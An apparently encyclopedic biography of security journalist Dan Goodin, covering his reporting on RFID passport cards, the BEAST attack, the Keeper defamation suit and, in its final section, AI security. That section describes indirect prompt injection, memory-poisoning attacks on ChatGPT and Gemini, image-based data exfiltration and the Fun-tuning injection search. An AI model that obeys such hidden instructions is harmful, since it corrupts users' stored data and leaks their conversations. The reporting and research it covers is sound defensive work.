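# Dan Goodin: security journalist and senior security editor at Ars Technica

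## Reporting before Ars Technica

Dan Goodin is a technology journalist in San Francisco and the senior security editor of Ars Technica, a technology news site. He writes about flaws in computer systems, the people who find them and the companies that have to repair them. His earlier employers include CNET News.com, The Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press, and much of his work for them concerned lawsuits, domain names and the price of computer chips. He then covered security for The Register, a British technology site.

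Security reporters write about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the design should forbid, such as reading a stranger's email. Researchers find them by reading code, by feeding a program input that its makers never expected, or by showing in theory that a system leaks more information than it should. A company can easily dismiss a theoretical finding, so the researcher often builds a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw. The researcher then discloses the flaw to the maker, usually in private and with some time to prepare a fix, and later to the public, often at a conference.

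Reporters normally get involved near the end of this process. They have to find out what the researcher has shown, which is often less than the title of the talk suggests, ask the maker and some uninvolved experts about it, and tell readers whether they are exposed. Publishing a detailed story before the fix can help criminals, but waiting leaves users unaware of the risk and takes some pressure off the maker.

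### Lawsuits, chips and Wikipedia

In September 1998 Goodin was covering Sun Microsystems' lawsuit against Microsoft for CNET News.com. Sun accused Microsoft of breach of contract and unfair competition over Java, Sun's programming language. Goodin's 23 September investigation, "Microsoft's holy war on Java", drew heavily on internal Microsoft emails that were not yet public. Salon's *21st Log* (1998) reported that Microsoft served him with a subpoena at his home two weeks later. Tom Pilla, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the company was not trying to discover Goodin's sources, only to recover confidential material that someone had leaked in violation of the court's protective order restricting who could see it.

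In court, Microsoft argued instead that it needed to identify the source to trace leaks, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Magistrate quashes Microsoft subpoena against web site reporter* (1999). Goodin asked the court in December to throw out the subpoena, and the magistrate, Patricia Trumbull, did so in late March 1999. "Numerous individuals" at Microsoft and the Department of Justice had received the email without being subject to the protective order, so she saw too little reason to think that Goodin's source had broken it. This gave Goodin weaker protection than a general right to refuse to name a source, because it depended on who else had the email.

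While that dispute was running, he also wrote about domain names. The Domain Name Handbook lists his CNET article of 20 January 1999 on the "little guys" who were fighting companies for their web addresses. By April 2001 he was a staff reporter at The Wall Street Journal. His article there, *Intel Price Cuts To Help Consumers, Hurt Chip Makers* (Goodin, 2001), reported that Intel would cut the prices of some of its fastest chips by 50% to 60%, when analysts had expected about 20%. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also listed The Industry Standard and Bloomberg News as employers in a short biography in *First Annual Top Journalist of 2010 Awards Announced* (2010). It gave no dates for either job, and bylines from both are lacking.

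Goodin was writing for the Associated Press when the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian ran two stories under his name, *Wikipedia tightens the rules following false article* (2005) and *Intel price cuts throw fork in AMD expansion plans* (2006). Both carry the sign-off "Sapa-AP", which marks agency copy. A newspaper in Spokane, Washington, also ran the Wikipedia story, under the title *Wikipedia stiffens rules to curb errors*, with an Associated Press byline and a San Francisco dateline.

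That story, from December 2005, is the closest his agency work came to his later subject. For 132 days, a Wikipedia biography had falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, responded by requiring people to register before they could create an article. He hoped to slow the flow of new articles to 1,500 a day, so that about 600 active volunteers could check them. Goodin noted that registration took only 15 to 20 seconds and required no email address, and that anyone could still edit existing articles without it. Seigenthaler thought the new barrier was worth little. CNET had the news first, but according to *In the news* (2005) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's own newspaper, most of the other outlets that covered the change took their information from Goodin's story. The Register (2005) was among those that credited "AP's Dan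 Goodin".

Goodin joined The Register between July 2006, the date of the Intel story, and February 2009, when his byline was appearing there. He was still writing for the site in September 2011. The two stories below come from those years. In both, a researcher built something that exploited a weakness others had treated as theoretical.

### Passport cards, read from a passing car

Goodin (2009), in *Passport RFIDs cloned wholesale by $250 eBay auction spree*, described a flaw that was already public. The previous year, researchers at the security company RSA and the University of Washington had found weaknesses in the US passport card, a credit-card-sized alternative to the passport for travel between the US and its near neighbours, and in the enhanced driver's licence, which a few states offered. Both contain an RFID (radio frequency identification) tag, a chip that responds to a radio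 signal by sending a unique serial number. Shippers and farmers use the same type of tag to track merchandise and cattle. The tag has no encryption, so a stranger with a reader receives the same number that a border officer would, and can program another tag to transmit it.

Chris Paget, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, built a kit to do this in the street. The Register described the kit as a Symbol XR400 tag reader, a Motorola antenna on the side of a Volvo, and a Dell laptop running a program Paget had written. The program kept prompting the reader to look for tags and logged each serial number that came back. Most of the parts came from eBay, for a total of $250. In a 20-minute drive around downtown San Francisco, the kit copied the tags of two passport cards without their owners' knowledge. Paget told Goodin that the aim was to "defeat the argument that you can't do it in the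 real world".

Two cards is a small number for a headline that says "wholesale", but only about 750,000 people had applied for the cards by then, so a random street would not have had many. Dark Reading's *Researcher demonstrates the ease of scanning and cloning new Homeland Security-issued ID* (2009) reported a different count but the same rate, with half a dozen cards found within an hour along Fisherman's Wharf.

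Reports differed on what Paget had copied. Dark Reading called the documents "electronic passports". The security expert Bruce Schneier also wrote about passports at first, but added a correction to *Cloning RFID Passports* (Schneier, 2009) saying that the demonstration involved passport cards and enhanced licences, "and not the passport itself". Goodin's opening sentence got this right, although his headline could mislead readers in the same way. Schneier also stressed that Paget had taken data off the chips and had not made fake passports. A thief with a cloned tag would still need a convincing card if an officer asked to see one. Tracking doesn't require forgery, because an RFID reader that has picked up a card's unique number once can recognise the card the next time.

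Goodin reported that researchers could read such tags from more than a mile away. Papers, Please!'s *Drive-by reader for RFID drivers licenses and passport cards* (2009), from a group that campaigns against identity checks, put the range of Paget's own kit at at least 30 feet. It argued that the result should surprise nobody, since the government had deliberately chosen tags that work at that range. If so, the cards were working as designed when they were read from a passing car, and a software update could not have fixed the problem. Paget concluded in iTnews' *Hackers clone passports in drive-by RFID heist* that RFID is "very unsuitable for tagging people".

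### BEAST and the encryption of the web

The subject of the second story affected far more people. Transport layer security, or TLS, is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website whose address begins with "https". It succeeded SSL, and people often use the old name for both. TLS uses digital certificates to show that the website is the real one, and earlier attacks had mostly targeted these certificates. For example, intruders at the certificate company DigiNotar had recently obtained a false certificate for Google.com, which was then used to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

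In September 2011, The Register's *Hackers break SSL encryption used by millions of sites* described BEAST (Browser Exploit Against SSL/TLS), a proof-of-concept attack by the researchers Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo. It worked against TLS 1.0 and earlier versions of the protocol. Duong believed it was the first attack to decrypt HTTPS requests.

The weakness lies in how TLS 1.0 chains blocks of text together. Before it encrypts a block, it combines that block with the previous encrypted one, so that repeated passages do not look alike to an eavesdropper. If $P_i$ is a block of plain text, $C_i$ is its encrypted form and $E$ is encryption with the secret key, then

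$$C_i = E(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

where $\oplus$ combines two blocks bit by bit, and combining anything with itself cancels it out. An eavesdropper can see every $C$ but no $P$. Suppose, however, that she can also make the browser encrypt text of her choice. She guesses that the secret block $P_i$ is equal to $G$. She notes the most recent encrypted block, $C_n$, and has the browser send $G \oplus C_{i-1} \oplus C_n$ as the next piece of text. The browser combines this with $C_n$, the two copies of $C_n$ cancel, and it ends up encrypting $G \oplus C_{i-1}$. If her guess was right, the result is identical to $C_i$, which she has already seen. So she can test guesses without ever learning the key.

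Guessing a whole block at once would take far too long, so the attacker shifts the text until a block contains only one unknown byte. She then has at most 256 possibilities to try before moving on to the next byte.

To do this, BEAST needed JavaScript in the victim's browser to send the chosen text and a "sniffer" on the network to watch the encrypted traffic. It targeted the authentication cookie, the string of characters a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Anyone who steals the cookie can get into the account. Duong and Rizzo planned to decrypt a PayPal cookie at Ekoparty, a security conference in Buenos Aires. At about two seconds per byte, decrypting a cookie of 1,000 to 2,000 characters would take between half an hour and a little over an hour. Shortly after the story appeared, Rizzo emailed to say that they had cut the time to under ten minutes.

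TLS 1.1, which fixed the flaw, had existed since 2006, but almost nobody used it. Goodin cited a study of the top million internet addresses by the security firm Qualys, which found that virtually all secure connections relied on TLS 1.0. He blamed in particular the security package inside Firefox and Chrome, and OpenSSL, the code library that millions of websites used. Neither offered the newer versions of TLS, presumably because the other didn't. Microsoft included them in its browser and server software but turned them off by default, as Opera did with TLS 1.2 in its browser. The Register corrected an error about Opera in the original story. Ivan Ristic, Qualys's director of engineering, told Goodin that "people will not improve things unless you give them a good reason", by which he meant an exploit. Ristic had also found that as many as 35 percent of websites had still not patched a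 different TLS flaw from November 2009.

Compatibility problems, as well as neglect, had delayed a fix. Duong told The Register that he and Rizzo had been working with browser makers and other vendors since early May, some four months before the story, and that every proposed fix was incompatible with some existing application. A website that moved entirely to TLS 1.1 or 1.2 would have lost the many customers whose browsers did not support those versions. Duong and Rizzo had disclosed the problem properly, but users still had no fix to install. Google was the first to act after publication, releasing a developer version of Chrome two days later that was designed to thwart the attack.

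The headline, that hackers had broken the encryption, also went beyond the evidence. The public demonstration was still days away, and the only support for the attack's speed and reach was the word of the two people who had built it. Goodin did ask an independent researcher, Trevor Perrin, about the claim. Perrin called BEAST "a legitimate threat" if it worked as quickly and widely as they claimed. The underlying weakness was much less in doubt, because cryptographers had described it years before.

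### The SANS awards

In March 2010, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, SANS named Goodin one of ten winners of its first Top Journalist Award. A panel of 75 journalists had voted on 25 finalists. Goodin was eighth on the list of winners, but that probably doesn't show how he ranked in the vote. SANS said it announced the winners "in order of most votes received", yet after the top two, Brian Krebs and Robert McMillan, the names run alphabetically from Poulsen to Zetter and then from Acohido to Lemos.

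The size of Krebs's lead is also uncertain. SANS reported that he received twice as many votes as the rest of the field combined, which would leave the other nine winners with at most a third of the total. In *Krebsonsecurity Author Twice Honored*, Krebs (2010) recalled SANS announcing that he had twice as many votes as McMillan, who came second. His version is easier to believe, since by his account the poll asked journalists to rank their peers. Krebs named Goodin among the winners whose work he recommended.

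SANS Institute's *Top Cyber Security Journalist Award Winners* lists Goodin's 2010 award with the passport card story as an example of his work. He won again in 2012, with a piece on password cracking as the example, and in 2014, with one on BadUSB, an attack that uses ordinary USB devices to compromise the computers they plug into. By the 2014 award, SANS listed his employer as Ars Technica. He was not among the winners in 2018.

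## Security editor at Ars Technica, and the Keeper lawsuit

Goodin joined Ars Technica in 2012, after working at The Register. Keeper Security's *Complaint* (2017), from its defamation suit against him, quotes his Ars byline, which gives that date and lists Bloomberg News among his former employers. The Bloomberg detail fits the SANS biography, though both accounts probably come from Goodin himself. In 2017 he was security editor and oversaw coverage of "malware, computer espionage and hardware hacking". He has since become senior security editor.

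Goodin's hardware coverage included the BadUSB story that won him his 2014 SANS award. He also explained security news to general audiences on Science Friday, a US radio programme. One segment covered a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that secures modern Wi-Fi networks. As with BEAST, the weakness was in a shared standard, so it affected many companies' products. Another segment covered "cryptojacking", in which an attacker secretly uses someone else's processor to earn cryptocurrency. Other security writers followed his work too. Brian Krebs, who came first in the 2010 SANS poll, tagged two 2022 KrebsOnSecurity posts with Goodin's name, one on a batch of Microsoft fixes and one on the LAPSUS$ crime group.

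His best-documented story from these years is a short one from December 2017, because the company it concerned took him to court over it.

### The flaw in Keeper

A password manager stores passwords in an encrypted vault, so people can use a different one for every site without having to remember them. Keeper, made by the Chicago company Keeper Security, had a desktop application and a separate extension that ran inside the browser and filled in usernames and passwords on login pages.

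Tavis Ormandy worked for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. In August 2016 he reported that Keeper's extension was placing trusted controls in untrusted web pages. Roughly speaking, a malicious page could fake the user's input to those controls, and the extension would run code with privileges that no web page should have. Keeper released a fix two days later.

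In December 2017 Ormandy set up a fresh copy of Windows 10 and found that Microsoft had included Keeper. According to SecurityWeek, a trade publication, he reproduced the attack from his old report with a few minor modifications. He called the result "a complete compromise of Keeper security, allowing any website to steal any password".

Ormandy had a copy of Windows that Microsoft supplied to developers. Engadget (2017) reported that Reddit users had also found the vulnerable version of Keeper after reinstalling ordinary copies of Windows, and in one case on a brand new laptop.

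The Google researcher who found the flaw reported it to Keeper on 14 December. The next day Keeper removed the faulty feature and disabled older versions of the extension, Google made the report public, and Goodin published his story. The argument was about the story's wording, and nobody has seriously faulted its timing. The fix was already out, so Goodin wasn't giving criminals a working attack on up-to-date software.

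### Three headlines in four days

Keeper contacted Goodin on the day of publication with a written list of what it considered false or misleading. He made some of the changes and refused others. By 19 December, when Keeper sued, the story had carried three headlines:

- "Microsoft is forcing users to install a critically flawed password manager"
- "Microsoft forced users to install a password manager with a critical flaw"
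- "For 8 days Windows bundled a password manager with a critical plugin flaw"

Keeper sued Goodin and Ars Technica's owner, which does business as Condé Nast, in federal court in Chicago. It accused them of defamation, commercial disparagement and violating Illinois's deceptive trade practices law. It sought damages, legal costs, a full retraction and the removal of the story. The complaint gives examples of alleged falsehoods, quoting eleven statements from the original story, eight from the first revision and five from the second. Most concern how old the flaw was, whether it came with Windows, how dangerous it was, or how carefully Microsoft checks the software it bundles.

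Keeper had a good point about the bug's age, which matters a lot to a company that sells security. Goodin's original subheading referred to a "16-month-old bug", which would lead most readers to think, wrongly, that the bug had been there for 16 months. Keeper Security pointed out in its *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2018) that it had fixed the first flaw in August 2016 and that the new one arrived with an update on 8 December 2017. Users were therefore exposed for about a week.

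A month before Keeper filed that brief, the defence had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2018) that the same kind of flaw had appeared in the same component in August 2016, and that Ormandy had exposed both with essentially the same test code. This is a fair defence of the revised story, in which Goodin called the new flaw "almost identical" to the old one, but a much weaker defence of the phrase "16-month-old bug". Keeper went too far when it denied that the two flaws were even similar, because an attack from 2016 that still works after minor changes is strong evidence that they were.

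The dispute about bundling is more evenly balanced. Microsoft had included the desktop application, but the flaw was in the extension. Keeper listed five conditions for losing a password: the user had to install the extension, sign in to it, have passwords stored in the vault and visit a malicious site, and the site had to inject a particular kind of malicious code. Sophos News (2017), the news site of another security company, agreed that having the software did not by itself expose anyone.

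Keeper also conceded, however, that its application directed users to install the extension. The defence called this part of the default setup, and SecurityWeek reported that the extension came with the application unless users opted out. Nicholas Weaver, one of several security specialists whose reactions appear in Techdirt's *Keeper Security Files Bullshit SLAPP Suit Against Ars Technica*, asked who would tolerate a password manager without its browser extension. (Several readers replied underneath that they would, and that they copied and pasted their passwords.)

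So someone who used Keeper as its maker intended would probably have had the flawed component, while someone who ignored the application was safe. Goodin wrote from the start that Windows 10 users weren't vulnerable unless they opened Keeper and trusted it with their passwords, but he mentioned that the flaw was in the extension only when he revised the story. In its report on the lawsuit, The Washington Times (2017) confused the application with the extension, describing Keeper itself as a browser plug-in that came with new versions of Windows 10.

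Keeper alleged that every version of the story left out the steps needed for an attack. This is hard to reconcile with another part of its complaint, which lists as false a sentence from the first revision in which Goodin said that users had to open Keeper, log in, install the plugin and visit a malicious website. Those are most of the steps Keeper itself listed. In its March brief, Keeper quoted a shorter form of the sentence that omits the malicious website but still mentions the plugin.

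Keeper also stressed that no customer had lost any information. Nobody produced evidence to the contrary, but Goodin had reported only a vulnerability and hadn't claimed a theft in any of the statements that Keeper quoted.

### The legal arguments and the end of the case

Under Illinois law, a statement doesn't have to be accurate in every detail as long as its "gist" or "sting" is true, so Keeper could be right about the subheading and still lose. Ars Technica said the sting was that Keeper's product had a vulnerability that Keeper was forced to fix, and that much the same thing had happened 16 months before. Keeper called this a rewritten and more convenient version of the story, and said the sting was that it had left its customers exposed for 16 months without noticing. Much of the defamation claim depended on which of these a reader would have taken away.

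The defence also relied on an Illinois rule that courts must prefer a harmless reading of a statement if that reading is reasonable. It argued that the remarks about "forcing" users and about poor vetting were aimed at Microsoft, which wasn't suing. It said "critically flawed" was an opinion, and that Goodin had set out the facts behind it and linked to Ormandy's reports so readers could judge for themselves. It also argued that Keeper was a public figure because it described itself as an "innovator and leader" in its field. Under US law, a public figure suing for defamation has to show "actual malice", which means that the writer knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it.

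That last requirement would have been hard for Keeper to meet. It alleged that Goodin hadn't checked his facts with Keeper or Microsoft before publishing, but the defence cited precedent that this isn't enough. Techdirt's *Keeper Security Reminds Everyone Why You Shouldn't Use It* added that a reporter who answers a company's objections and corrects some of his wording isn't behaving like someone who set out to publish falsehoods. Techdirt openly sided with Goodin, but its argument seems right, because the corrections are evidence against malice even though they also suggest the first version had problems.

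The defence was asking the judge to throw out the case before either side had presented evidence, and at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Keeper's best reply was that the court therefore couldn't rely on Ormandy's opinion that the two flaws were alike.

The defence also filed a *Defendants' Special Motion to Strike Pursuant to California Anti-SLAPP Act*. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit that punishes critics through the cost and worry of defending it, whether or not the plaintiff wins. Many US states, including Illinois, have laws that let defendants end such suits early. Techdirt considered California's law stronger than Illinois's, and the defence wanted the court to apply it because Goodin lived in California. Keeper objected to the use of California law in an Illinois case, a question on which courts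 have disagreed in other cases.

The case ended on 30 March 2018 with the dismissal of both Keeper's suit and the anti-SLAPP motion. Ars Technica added further clarifications to the story and later changed its headline to "For 8 days Windows offered a preloaded password manager with a plugin vulnerability". This removed the word "critical"; Ars Technica had already removed "forcing" before the suit. Because both filings ended on the same day and the story gained new clarifications, the outcome looks more like an agreement than a judge's decision about who was right. The story stayed online, although Keeper had asked for its removal.

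### What other security people made of it

Most of the public reaction favoured Goodin. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he would avoid Keeper's products because he saw such a lawsuit as a sign of "incompetent security practices". Andy Greenberg of Wired called Goodin one of the most technically knowledgeable reporters he knew. The researcher Robert Graham recalled that Goodin had once interviewed him, then told him he was wrong, and turned out to be correct. These colleagues and sources had their own reasons to dislike lawsuits over security reporting, though Graham did cite a specific incident.

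A minority in the industry took Keeper's side and said that Goodin sensationalised many of his stories, according to SecurityWeek's *Keeper Sues Ars Technica Over Reporting on Critical Flaw*. SecurityWeek also reported that Keeper had threatened to sue the Dutch security firm Fox-IT in 2013, after Fox-IT found a critical flaw in a Keeper product.

Eleven days after the dismissal, more than 50 researchers, reporters and other specialists signed the *Expert Statement* (2018) in support of security research. They cited Keeper's suit, and another against a researcher who had investigated a publicly accessible spam server, as examples of "unwarranted and opportunistic" legal action. They worried that people who fear a lawsuit will stop reporting flaws privately to companies and instead publish them anonymously before any fix exists. The signatories included Blaze, Bruce Schneier and Ronald Rivest,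 a co-inventor of RSA encryption.

An investigation by the technology site ZDNet, summarised by Boing Boing, provided some evidence of such an effect on the press. ZDNet had dropped three security stories within a year because the researchers behind them gave up their work for fear of legal threats. Keeper later opened a public programme for reporting vulnerabilities in its products.

### Complaints from a WordPress security business

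Critics have since repeated the charge of sensationalism, most persistently Plugin Vulnerabilities, a business that warns paying customers about flaws in plugins, the add-ons for WordPress websites. It has criticised Goodin by name since at least 2019. In April of that year it called the premise of his article on "ancient Linux servers", published about five years earlier, false because some of the hacked websites didn't run Linux. In December 2024 it accused him of "making things up", specifically an override mechanism for WordPress's official plugin directory.

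One of its complaints, from January 2024, was about Goodin's story "A 'ridiculously weak' password causes disaster for Spain's No. 2 mobile carrier". Plugin Vulnerabilities objected that a weak password matters only if an attacker guesses it, and that malware had reportedly stolen this one. The objection is correct. Malware can steal a strong password as easily as a weak one, so if that account of the theft is right, the weakness can't have caused the disaster.

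But Plugin Vulnerabilities knew about the malware from the fourth paragraph of Goodin's story. He had reported the fact that contradicted his headline, which is careless but not fabrication. The original Keeper story had a similar problem, since its headline referred to "forcing users" but its text was about some Windows 10 computers.

Another complaint, from April 2023, concerned a flaw in the WordPress plugin Elementor Pro. Goodin wrote that more than 12 million sites were running the plugin, while the news site Bleeping Computer put the number at 11 million. According to Plugin Vulnerabilities, neither gave a source. If so, that's a reasonable criticism of both, since readers use such numbers to decide how worried to be. But Plugin Vulnerabilities has a commercial interest in making it, because it sells information about the same flaws that Goodin and other reporters describe for free.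 It benefits when website owners decide that the press isn't reliable enough.

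## AI products enter the security beat, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), at the end of November 2022. An LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and answers requests written in ordinary language. Security researchers and reporters first worried that criminals would use ChatGPT to write malicious software. By 2024 Goodin was also writing about attacks on the chatbot's own users.

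### Malware with a chatbot's help

Much of the early alarm came from Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023). The security company's analysts searched underground forums for people using ChatGPT to commit crimes and described three cases from late December 2022. One forum member shared a program that searched a victim's computer for 12 common file types, compressed the files it found and sent them to a server. Another, who went by USDoD, posted an encryption script that he said was the first script he had ever written, and confirmed that ChatGPT had helped him. A third was building an underground marketplace, though the code he published only looked up cryptocurrency prices.

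Check Point itself called these tools "pretty basic". Someone would have had to fix the errors in USDoD's script before it could become ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The hacker who wrote the file-stealing program had already shared other hacking tools, so he was not a beginner whom ChatGPT had made dangerous.

Bruce Schneier quoted news coverage of the findings in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023). He thought the code "isn't that good, but it's a start", and that it mattered because it gave unskilled hackers new abilities. A month later, MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) was more dismissive, arguing that ChatGPT struggled to write working code at all and that the sample code in another article about ChatGPT malware didn't run. That was a fair objection to the ChatGPT of early 2023, but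 the technology later improved, as Schneier had predicted.

### How text can take over a chatbot

A conventional program can keep its instructions separate from the material it works on. A word processor, for example, opens a letter without carrying out any instructions written in it. But an LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document or web page the user wants summarised as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has only learned to treat the parts differently, and it doesn't always do so.

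Prompt injection exploits this. It is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, and it is "indirect" when the attacker hides it in material that the model reads for its user. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, give a formal definition. If $T$ is the trusted text, $A$ is the attacker's text, $\parallel$ joins the two and $y$ is the answer the attacker wants, then an injection succeeds when

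$$\mathrm{LLM}(T \parallel A) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(A) \approx y$$

In other words, the model responds roughly as if the trusted text weren't there.

The harm depends on what the chatbot can do. If it can only write a summary, the user gets a bad summary. If it can also read email, fetch images from the internet or keep notes about its user, an attacker who controls one web page may be able to use all of those abilities.

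### False memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a memory feature in February 2024 and rolled it out to free and paying users at the start of September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT stores short notes about a user, such as a name or a favourite food, and adds them to the text the model reads in later conversations. An attacker who can write one of these notes gets another chance to influence the model each time the user starts a new chat.

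The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested this in the spring and described the results on his blog, Embrace The Red. He hid instructions in a Google document, an image and a web page, and had ChatGPT read each of them. The instructions in the document and the image worked, and each one in the document became a separate memory. The web page failed at first, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection to browsing, but Rehberger found ways around it that worked some of the time. He could plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones. The user's main warning was a small "Memory updated" notice.

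Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, perhaps because it saw the problem as a model error that better training would make less common. Most security people would call it a vulnerability in any kind of software, because a stranger's document had changed the data stored in a user's account without the user's permission. Rehberger made much the same argument.

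In June he sent OpenAI a more serious proof of concept, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction to send the user's conversations to a server that Rehberger controlled. The attack used a known method of stealing data. ChatGPT displayed an image from that server and included the user's words in the address it requested, so the server received them. The image could be invisible. Because the instruction was in ChatGPT's memory, the attack continued in new conversations unrelated to the original web page.

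Rehberger had first reported the image method in April 2023. OpenAI responded that December by checking whether an address was safe to load, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and according to Rehberger, the Mac and Android apps had the same flaw in 2024. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report. The fix stopped the app from sending data out through this method, but documents and websites could still plant memories.

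Goodin covered the attack that autumn. Anvilogic's *Memory Manipulation Vulnerability in ChatGPT Raises Concerns for Data Exfiltration* (2024) credits the Ars Technica story to him and quotes his advice that users watch for signs that ChatGPT had added a memory and regularly review the stored ones. Rehberger recommended the same. The advice was sensible because OpenAI had not stopped attackers from planting memories, but regular checks are a burden for people who use a chatbot to save effort.

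The attack was also easy to misunderstand. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), a target only had to have ChatGPT view a link "that hosted a malicious image". Rehberger described the web page as carrying the malicious instructions and the image as only the means of getting data out. One of Schneier's readers concluded that OpenAI should start by fixing the "susceptibility to malicious images", a change that would have left the memories just as easy to corrupt.

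Attackers could still corrupt ChatGPT's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes a later attack on ChatGPT's browsing. OpenAI was using a second model to read web pages, one that couldn't see the user's memories, presumably to contain this sort of attack. Tenable's researchers got the second model to pass instructions to the first, which let them plant and steal memories. OpenAI had not released a fix when Tenable published.

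### Google's "low" rating for Gemini

In February 2025 Rehberger did something similar with Gemini, Google's chatbot, which had recently gained a memory feature for paying subscribers. Google had anticipated part of the problem, so Gemini generally wouldn't use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted material.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got round this by separating the instruction from the action. A user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein. Hidden text in the document told Gemini to end its summary with a friendly question and to save certain "facts" if the user gave an ordinary answer such as "yes". When the user answered, Gemini treated the reply as a request from the user and saved them. In later sessions, its memory still included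 the claims that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

Ars Technica reported the attack and got a statement from Google. Goodin probably wrote the site's Gemini and DeepSeek stories, but this is unconfirmed because the outlets that repeated them in early 2025 credited only Ars Technica. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces much of the Gemini story, including Google's reasons for rating the likelihood and impact as low. Google thought an attack was unlikely because someone would have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the hidden instruction. It thought the impact was low because memories have a limited effect on a session, and it didn't think attackers could use the method on a large scale.

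Rehberger credited Google for notifying users when Gemini saves a memory, though he expected many to ignore the message. He still disagreed with the rating. He argued that a corrupted memory could lead Gemini to withhold information from a user or give false information, and that getting someone to continue a conversation is "probably not that difficult".

He made the stronger argument about likelihood. People use Gemini to summarise documents they didn't write, so an attacker needs little trickery to get them to summarise a malicious one, and most users would answer the question without thinking about it. Google's view of the impact is easier to defend, at least for this demonstration. The false memories changed what Gemini told one user but, unlike the ChatGPT attack, sent nothing to the attacker. That could change as Google gives Gemini more to do. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later included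 memory poisoning in their list of attacks on Gemini, crediting Rehberger, alongside attacks that misuse the assistant's tools.

### Using Gemini to attack Gemini

Rehberger wrote his injections by hand. In March 2025 Ars Technica reported that Labunets and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Wisconsin had developed a way to automate part of the work.

Their method used Google's fine-tuning service, which lets developers train a copy of Gemini on their own examples. For each example, the service reports a "loss", a number that measures how far the model's answer was from the desired one. Training normally adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The researchers set the size of the adjustment close to zero, so the model stayed practically the same and they could use the loss to score their attack. They submitted an injection with the answer they wanted,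 and a lower loss meant Gemini was closer to giving that answer.

After that it was a matter of searching. The researchers surrounded an existing injection with short strings of text, tried about a thousand variations at each step, and kept the one with the lowest loss. If $L$ is the reported loss, they were looking for

$$A^{*} = \arg\min_{A} \; L(T \parallel A,\; y)$$

The resulting strings look like nonsense to a human reader. Google's service also shuffled the examples before reporting their scores, so the researchers had to work out which score belonged to which variation.

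The researchers tested the method on 40 injections from a public benchmark. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini gave the attacker's answer without mentioning the hidden instruction. For comparison, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the real losses.

| Model | Original injections | Search with random scores | Search with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
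| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The middle column deserves more attention than it got, because nearly half of the improvement came from trying many random variations and keeping the best, which doesn't require the fine-tuning service. Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025) reported that the method had more than doubled the success rates, which is true of 1.5 Flash but not quite of 1.0 Pro. The attack was much worse at some tasks, such as sending users to a fake password page, where it succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time.

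The whole set of attacks cost less than $10, but a single attack took about 15 hours against 1.0 Pro and 60 hours against 1.5 Flash.

The researchers had told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. When the story came out four months later, Google gave only a general statement that defending against such attacks was "an ongoing priority". In early April it blocked very small training adjustments and required developers to submit examples in batches of at least four, so that nobody could match a score to a single input. It is unclear whether the publicity led Google to act sooner. The researchers had warned that any fix would make the service less useful to honest developers, who rely on the same controls and scores.

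### DeepSeek and the conversations that weren't leaked

Some flaws in AI products have little to do with AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot app in January 2025 that quickly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US. NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, analyzed the iPhone version and urged businesses and governments to remove it. The developers had switched off an Apple protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted, and the app sent some data without encryption. It also used an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the app, where anyone who examined the code could find it. AppleInsider reported that Andrew Hoog, NowSecure's co-founder, told Ars Technica that DeepSeek was "not equipped or willing to provide basic security protections".

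These were bad mistakes for such a popular app. The unencrypted data that NowSecure described consisted of registration and device details, such as the language setting and operating system, and its example of the weak encryption showed a user ID that the app had generated. The addresses the app used for chats and logins began with "https", though a reader could easily have thought that it was sending chats unencrypted. A week earlier, researchers at the security firm Wiz had found a separate DeepSeek database containing chat histories that was open to anyone on the internet.

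The app also sent data to Volcengine, a cloud service run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. NowSecure listed "data sharing" with ByteDance as a risk, but KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that NowSecure didn't know whether ByteDance was doing more than renting out its servers. NowSecure also sells the kind of app testing that its report recommended. That is more a reason to read its warnings carefully than to dismiss them, because its technical findings are specific enough for others to check.

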